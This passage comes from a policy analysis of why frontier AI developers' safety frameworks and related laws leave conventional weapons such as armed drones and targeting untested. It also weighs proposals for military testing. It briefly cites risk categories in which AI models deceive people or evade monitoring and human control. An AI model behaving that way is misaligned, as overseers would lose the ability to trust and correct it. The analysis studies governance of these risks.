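If legal definitions caused developers to leave out conventional weapons, the laws should have come first. Mostly they did not:

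- Anthropic dates the first version of its policy to 19 September 2023.
- OpenAI published its first framework that December, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*. In that version OpenAI tracked cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy.
- Google DeepMind (2024) followed in May 2024 with autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. It was the third frontier developer to adopt such a framework, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.
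- Meta signed the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments in the same month and later wrote its own framework to carry them out.

The EU's Code of Practice and California's law both date from 2025. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. California's legislature likewise called such frameworks an established industry practice.

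Critics had also noticed the omission before the state laws existed, so California's definition of catastrophic risk cannot explain it. *Mind the Gap* (October 2024), a paper on foundation models in military intelligence, surveillance and targeting, criticised the policy debate for largely avoiding national-security risks other than CBRN weapons, and for relying on computation thresholds and limits to the release of weights.

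Governments may still have influenced the early lists. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 imposed testing and reporting requirements on developers, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security*. It also required NIST, the US standards agency, to write guidelines for evaluating harmful capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. Anthropic's policy came a few weeks before the order and OpenAI's framework a few weeks after it. Alternatively, the companies and officials may simply have shared worries. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the companies kept testing for both risks.

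Developers also borrow from one another. OpenAI based its five criteria partly on Meta's framework, so an omission at one company could have spread to others without any legislator's involvement.

### Where a law did change a list

Manipulation is the best test of whether a law can add a risk to the list a developer assesses. OpenAI tracked persuasion in 2023 but left it out of the April 2025 version of its framework. The EU's Code then made assessing harmful manipulation compulsory. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices meet legal requirements in California and the EU. Its four risk categories are harmful manipulation, CBRN weapons, cyber offence and loss of control.

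The Code put manipulation back on a list of risks, but it seems to have had little effect on testing. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than evaluations before release, and it sets detailed capability tiers for the other three risks but not for this one.

A comparison between companies points to the same conclusion. Google and OpenAI signed the Code, and both now list manipulation. Meta had not signed by the end of July 2026, and the three areas in its framework do not include manipulation, even though it added loss of control that year. However, three companies are a very small sample, and Google DeepMind may have added manipulation for reasons unrelated to the Code.

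OpenAI's legal document also borrows from California's statute in defining loss of control, which includes the statute's four crimes, from murder to theft, if a model commits them autonomously. Read literally, this definition could cover the drone in case 3. But the tiers for loss of control describe complex software projects, deception and the evasion of monitoring. None of them covers whether a model can find a target or tell a soldier from a civilian. In the CBRN and cyber categories, the upper tiers largely repeat thresholds OpenAI published a year earlier, before California passed its law. The company seems to have attached the legal wording to tests it already had.

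The document's general definition of systemic risk is wider than California's. It includes any foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths in a single incident, however they occur. The concert attack fits that definition but none of the four categories, which OpenAI says it chose through its own analysis and after considering legal requirements. The document does not show how much each influenced the choice.

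Anthropic keeps its main policy more separate from the law. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning rather than a statutory definition, and deals with California's requirements in separate documents. This shows that a narrow statute need not limit a company's own list of risks. But Anthropic applies "catastrophic risk" to harms such as existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems, and an attack with conventional drones is unlikely to cause harm on that scale.

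### Evidence that could settle the question

The order of events makes it unlikely that laws caused the original omission. They may still help to preserve it, because a developer that adds an optional test may find a problem it then has to fix, while its competitors can comply without looking. That is plausible, but nobody appears to have shown that it happens. Several kinds of evidence would help:

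- The reports that providers send to the EU's AI Office should describe their search for risks beyond the four compulsory ones. If they rejected conventional weapons because the harm was not "systemic" under the Act, the legal definition mattered. If they rejected them because older tools were just as useful, it mattered less, although the Act's definition also asks whether a risk is specific to the most advanced models.
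- If the AI Office published a warning about AI-assisted drone attacks, researchers could see whether the Code's signatories added tests and other developers did not.
- Internal records from before 2025 might show whether developers considered conventional weapons and why they dropped them.
- If a state widened its definition, new tests soon afterwards would suggest that the earlier wording had been holding developers back. The result would be less clear if a real attack had prompted both the new law and the new tests.

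### The US task force on testing for national security

One official testing programme has explicitly included conventional military capabilities. On 20 November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, formed a task force called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the areas the task force was to research and test, including nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and "conventional military capabilities".

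The initial members came from the Pentagon (including the National Security Agency), the Department of Energy and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. They were to develop evaluation methods together, assess national security risks, and conduct red-teaming, a form of adversarial testing.

This membership could make up for secret information and expertise that developers lack. A company testing whether its model can identify a particular military vehicle may not have realistic sensor images or know how armed forces camouflage the vehicle. OpenAI likewise says that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. The Pentagon has much of the secret information, and the Energy Department's laboratories have experts on nuclear weapons.

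The announcement does not explain what "conventional military capabilities" means. Testers could ask whether a model would help an enemy design a missile, a private group build drones, or US forces plan an operation. The references to misuse by adversaries suggest that enemy use was the main concern. NIST describes no specific test in this area and gives no results.

The task force helped carry out National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden had issued shortly before. In June 2026 President Trump rescinded that memorandum with a new one on AI in national security. The White House said the old memorandum had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and made the armed forces dependent on single vendors. Neither complaint is about testing for dangerous capabilities.

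The task force continued after the change of president. The AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and NIST reported in May 2026 that people from more than ten agencies were taking part in the task force. Trump rescinded the memorandum a month later, and it is unclear whether the task force has kept its original remit.

### Voluntary testing before release

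CAISI's regular work with developers is narrower. Under voluntary agreements, it evaluates models before release, concentrating on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft have submitted models, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The three areas closely resemble those the developers test themselves, so CAISI's evaluations largely provide a second check on the same risks.

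On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that created another voluntary route. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency develop benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models, and that developers can then give the government access to such a model up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". These partners use their early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

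The order responded to models that are good at hacking. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) identifies Anthropic's Mythos, which can rapidly find weaknesses across computer networks, as a major reason for the government's discussions. If the benchmarks measure only cyber skills, a model that is excellent at coordinating drones but ordinary at hacking might not count as a frontier model.

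Outsiders cannot check the government's tests because the benchmarks are classified and the NSA administers them, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). The firm calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before deployment. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the new process may build on CAISI's existing evaluations, which would add biological and chemical risks but not conventional weapons.

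### Tests that nobody outside can count

Governments may be secretly testing general-purpose models for military capabilities. The Pentagon has good reason to find out how well a model plans operations or recognises vehicles before relying on it. The task force's members could also have run such tests. No public list shows how many tests have been run, on which models or with what results.

A secret test's design would also depend on the tester's purpose. An army that wants to use a model checks whether it works reliably with the army's own sensors and trained staff. To learn whether the same model would help the private group in case 1, testers would need an uplift study with people who have no military training or equipment. Good results on the army's test would not show whether the model would help that group, and the developer could not use them to set a threshold unless the government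 shared them.

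## Should duties follow the use or the capability?

A legislature that required developers to test whether their models help with conventional weapons would have to decide whether that duty should depend on the customer. Defenders of military exemptions would base the duty on how the model is used, because armies answer to their own governments and to the law of war. Critics would base it on what the model can do, because a developer tests its model before anyone knows who will use it.

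### The case for exempting military uses

States want to keep control of their own defence. A defence minister can weigh the danger of using an imperfect weapon against the danger of fighting without it, whereas a product-safety regulator assesses only the weapon. A parliament can also dismiss a minister who chooses badly. Gambula, who defended the sector's existing standards, told Besliu that constitutional and sovereignty constraints rule out US-style central oversight by the EU. He suggested that national authorities could voluntarily adopt shared frameworks such as EDSTAR, a European reference system for defence standards. EDSTAR helps equipment from different countries work together, but it doesn't measure how often a model makes errors such as mistaking a bus for a tank.

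ECNL answered the sovereignty argument while the AI Act was still a draft. It argued that the Act would not interfere with security policy and would only require systems to be accurate, robust and secure and to work as specified. Armies want those qualities too, but a regulator that can enforce them can also take a weapon off the market, which is a decision about defence.

Humanitarian law also fits weapons better than product law does. Product regulators assess whether a machine might hurt people, which is a poor test for weapons because they are designed to do so. The law of war instead limits whom a weapon may hurt and prohibits attacks expected to cause excessive harm to civilians. ECNL accepted that international law was the better framework for lethal force, but wanted the recital to name humanitarian and human rights law explicitly. However, a weapons review may come long after the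 developer has released the model.

Secrecy is a practical obstacle to testing military uses. A realistic test of a targeting tool needs images from military sensors, and an enemy could learn from a published score which camouflage works. Most civilian regulators have neither the clearances nor the data. This is a good reason to have someone else do the testing, but not to skip it. For example, developers can submit their models for testing on the US government's cyber benchmarks even though the benchmarks are classified.

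Some abilities that are dangerous in private hands also have lawful military uses. No army may use a nerve agent in war, so a developer can treat help with one as harmful whoever asks. But an army may lawfully use an armed drone, and the help that makes a private group more dangerous may also let a country under attack defend itself. If a law listed drone guidance as a danger, developers might train their models to refuse all such requests, and lawful customers would lose a useful tool. That is a reason to choose safeguards carefully, but a duty to measure an ability does not oblige anyone to remove it, and a defence ministry would benefit from knowing the result.

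### One set of weights for every customer

A purpose-based rule works best when a product has one purpose. *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) argues that sorting the capabilities of general-purpose models into military and civilian is "in principle" very difficult, and that the distinction will probably fade as the models improve. The model in the test cases has the same weights whether a drone builder, a ministry or a school uses it.

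The developer decides before release which safeguards to train into the model, how well to guard the weights and whether to publish them. At that point it doesn't know most of its customers. If the law tied the assessment to the customer's purpose, the developer would have nothing to assess when the results could most affect these decisions.

An exemption that applies later cannot make up for a missing test. Somebody can still test the model after a ministry buys it, but the developer cannot recall weights it has already published. The ministry's own tests also wouldn't cover misuse by others.

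These arguments show that an exemption should not attach to a model, but not that a civilian regulator should supervise the army that uses it. The AI Act already separates rules for models from supervision of military use, and developers in the EU can still leave a model's conventional-weapons capabilities untested because these are not on the list of risks they must assess. Repealing the military exemption would therefore change little about what developers test, unless legislators also changed that list.

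### How much a model adds

One objection to adding conventional weapons to the list is that a model contributes little to what attackers can already do. Armed groups fly drones with explosives now, and manuals and videos explain how. Human uplift studies can measure how much a model adds.

In a hypothetical study, 10% of novices using only the internet might get a drone to drop a weight on a target, compared with 13% of those with a model's help. A regulator could reasonably ignore an uplift of three percentage points. If the task were to keep twenty drones in formation while someone jammed their radios, the rates might be 1% and 25%, a much more worrying difference.

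*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes this kind of comparison as a common threshold for CBRN weapons. The baseline is what people can find in internet archives, scientific literature and technical manuals. The paper recommends uplift studies with human participants, and adds that an existing, unreduced danger does not justify a lax evaluation of the model.

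Gupta and Reddie (2026) provide some of the best evidence for the objection in *The LLM Mirage*, although they want more military testing. They report that Ukraine's armed forces use models with millions of parameters, about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models. These run on hardware about 14 times less powerful than Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip. They also describe Zhousidun, a data set of Chinese origin for training software to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Someone who can build such a small, specialised system may not need a frontier model.

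A general-purpose model might still help an inexperienced group build the specialised one, for instance by writing the training code or labelling the images. An uplift study would measure that help. NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, reached a similar position on open-weight models. It found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restrictions, but recommended that the government collect more. Missing evidence is a reason to measure models as well as to hesitate before restricting them. Developers accepted this reasoning for CBRN weapons, since they were already testing models for CBRN risks in 2024, when *Mind the Gap* called the danger hypothetical.

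The objection holds for simple drones, and perhaps for target recognition, where small specialised software already works. It does not settle the question for harder tasks that only the newest models may be able to help with, and developers cannot identify those tasks without some testing.

### Where to draw a threshold

The other objection is that almost any engineering skill is useful to an army, so nobody can separate dangerous models from ordinary ones. Software that plans a delivery route can plan an attack route, and a model that finds diseased crops in aerial photographs works much like one that finds tanks.

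Gupta and Reddie base their answer on what a system can do immediately or after minor changes. A crop-monitoring system that would need substantial retraining to identify military targets falls outside their definition of AI weaponization. This test suits narrow systems but not general-purpose models, which may need only a new instruction to switch from monitoring crops to identifying tanks. The definition also covers systems that create an "asymmetric advantage in conflict", including through intelligence analysis and logistics. They would limit this to capabilities that could plausibly change the outcome of a war, but someone would still have to decide which capabilities qualify.

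Their proposed tests are more precise than the definition, because each would specify the data, the measure of performance, the conditions and the hardware. For target recognition, evaluators could take a collection of overhead images such as xView, degrade the sensor data, and measure precision and recall. Precision is the share of marked objects that are targets, and recall is the share of targets that the model marks. Suppose a scene contains 100 military vehicles and the model marks 80 of them, along with 10 other objects, such as a school bus. Its precision is 80/90, or about 89%, and its recall is 80/100, or 80%.

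Evaluators can therefore set a threshold for a particular task. Choosing the number takes judgement, as it does in biology, where the same knowledge helps people make vaccines and pathogens. Deciding what the developer should do when a model crosses the threshold is harder. A model that refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen inconveniences a few specialists, but one that refused to identify vehicles in photographs would be much less useful to insurers, traffic planners and many others.

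The objection is convincing against a general category of "military usefulness", but much weaker against a short list of tasks with few civilian uses, such as coordinating armed drones under jamming.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention's two tests

The Chemical Weapons Convention had to deal with a similar problem, because many chemicals that can kill people also have ordinary uses. It combines a purpose test with lists of chemicals. Article II treats toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons unless the holder intends them for a permitted purpose and their types and quantities are consistent with that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. Military purposes are also permitted if they have no connection with chemical weapons and do not rely on toxicity as a method of warfare.

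*Fundamental Provisions*, from India's National Authority CWC, explains that the condition on types and quantities guards against abuse of the condition on intent. Thiodiglycol, for example, is an ingredient in some inks and a precursor of mustard gas. If an ink factory held fifty times as much as it could ever use in ink, its stated purpose would not protect it.

The treaty also has lists, called schedules, of chemicals for companies and inspectors to monitor. The examples in this table come from the OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals*, and the thresholds from the UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a guide for industry.

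| Group | Examples of lawful use | When a site is open to inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, such as ricin and saxitoxin | Medical research, tests of protective equipment | Any declared production facility |
| Schedule 2, such as thiodiglycol | Inks, dyes, resins | Above 10 kilograms, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes a year, depending on the chemical |
| Schedule 3, such as phosgene | Plastics, farm chemicals | Above 200 tonnes a year |
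| Unlisted organic chemicals | Many industrial products | Above 200 tonnes a year |

Companies must declare Schedule 2 chemicals at a tenth of the level that triggers inspection, according to UK government notes (2025). The rules also bar any state from producing more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals a year or holding more than one tonne at any time.

The last row of the table is the closest parallel to general-purpose AI. Inspectors visit these plants because their versatile equipment could also make toxic chemicals, even if the company has never tried. Like the computation thresholds in AI laws, the 200-tonne threshold is a rough way to decide who deserves attention. Inspectors verify the company's declaration and check that no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals are present, but they do not try to find out everything the plant could make. A visit takes up to 24 hours, plus time for the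 report, and British officials attend to help protect commercial secrets.

The convention suggests two improvements on a simple military exemption. First, a claim of military purpose could depend on observable facts, such as whether the model version a ministry receives and the equipment it connects to the model fit the use it has named. Second, models with any capability on a short list could require testing whatever the customer's purpose. The convention binds armed forces too, so states have already accepted some outside checks on defence work.

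The comparison with chemical weapons has limits. States agreed to ban chemical weapons, so an inspector is looking for something unlawful. Most conventional weapons are lawful, so an inspector who found that a ministry's model was good at guiding drones would have found nothing unlawful. Quantity is also a poor guide for models, because people can easily copy the weights. Test scores are less stable than measured quantities of a chemical such as thiodiglycol, because a better prompt can raise a model's score overnight.

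### The 2023 executive order's open list

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), issued in October 2023, defined the models it covered by capability. A "dual-use foundation model" was trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters and had a wide range of applications. It also had to perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or be easy to modify so that it did. A model that met these criteria was covered even if it had safeguards.

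The order gave three examples of such risks: making CBRN weapons much easier for non-experts, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. These resemble the three routes in California's SB 53, but the order introduced them with "such as by", which left the list open, so a model that let non-experts build swarms of armed drones could also have met the definition.

The reporting duties were narrower. The Commerce Department had to require developers to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of adversarial tests based on guidance from NIST. Until that guidance existed, developers had to report the results of any tests they had run in certain areas, such as biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, self-replication and the use of software or tools "to influence real or virtual events". A test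 in which a model flew a drone might have fallen under the last area, but a developer that had never run such a test would have had no result to report.

In practice, the reporting duties depended on how much computation was used to train a model. Until the Commerce Department set other conditions, they applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the data were mainly biological sequences. *Mind the Gap* observed that almost no existing model passed this threshold, so military uses at the time effectively escaped reporting. The requirement that a model have tens of billions of parameters would also have excluded the small models used in Ukraine.

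President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It had lasted less than fifteen months, probably too short a time to establish whether the open list covered conventional weapons. A statute with the same definition would be harder to repeal, but an open list gives developers less certainty than SB 53's closed one. A regulator could reduce the uncertainty by publishing the tasks it counts as dangerous.

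### Proposals from 2024 to 2026

Gupta and Reddie propose adding a conventional-weapons category to testing, alongside CBRN weapons and cyberattack. It would cover military functions, including target recognition in poor conditions and coordination that continues despite simulated losses. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, would oversee the testing, and companies' models would run on a secure public computing system. This could close the gap in case 1, where a private group builds armed drones, if the tests covered the group's tasks. Gupta and Reddie acknowledge that central testing could become a bottleneck, that developers could optimise their models for the benchmarks, and that a focus on state security could draw attention away from harm to civilians.

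*The GPT Dilemma* calls for evaluations of defence models so that states can better understand what the models do in a military context. These evaluations would help the ministry in case 2 more than they would help anyone worried about the private group.

Gupta and Reddie would also impose duties regardless of the customer. "Any actor" that wanted to deploy or export advanced capabilities would have to show that those capabilities do not materially increase risk. Chipmakers would give testers access to new hardware, and owners of large data sets would provide samples. The duty to show this would not depend on the amount of computation, so it could cover small specialised systems as well as the contractor's drone in case 3. Meeting it would be a heavy burden, particularly for small laboratories, and nobody can prove that a general-purpose model has no dangerous use. The standard also makes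 little sense for weapons, because armies buy them to endanger enemies. A duty to measure the capability and disclose the result would be easier to apply.

By contrast, *Mind the Gap*, by Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, suggests separating military AI from commercial models and removing personal data from the training of commercial ones, because that data can help armies identify and track people. If armies used only their own models, developers would know the purpose before training began, and a purpose-based exemption would work again. But each army would need its own very expensive model, and the US presidential memorandum of June 2026 works against separation by pushing for adoption of the most advanced models. Separation also would not stop the private group in case 1 from using a commercial model.

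The nearest existing scheme for confidential reporting to a security body is the voluntary one that President Trump created in June 2026. Under the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), the director of the NSA decides which models qualify, based on their cyber capabilities alone. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that a draft from May would have allowed up to 90 days of early access instead of 30, and that some industry officials wanted 14.

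The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. Storing sensitive details of many models in federal systems could also attract attackers. The service says Congress might consider whether to require testing before release.

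Extending this scheme to drones and targeting would address the secrecy problem, because the NSA is part of the Pentagon and can work with classified data. But it would also give the results to a department that buys weapons. Officials who learned that a model was excellent at coordinating drones might be more eager to use it than to restrict it, and the public could not check their decision.

Nobody appears to have published a detailed proposal for passing developers' test evidence to weapons reviewers. Gupta and Reddie treat Article 36 reviews as a precedent for judging AI by its effects, but they want their test results to inform the Commerce Department's export thresholds. A state could start by using its purchase contracts to require the developer to hand over relevant test results, describe the training data and announce each new version. The state could also promise to tell the developer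 about any weakness that might affect other customers.

This would help in cases 2 and 3, where neither the developer nor the army has to tell the other what its tests found. Developers would have to reveal some trade secrets, and armies some information about their weapons. The reviewers would still need to test the finished drone or ranking tool, and would gain little from a developer that had never tested anything relevant to targeting.
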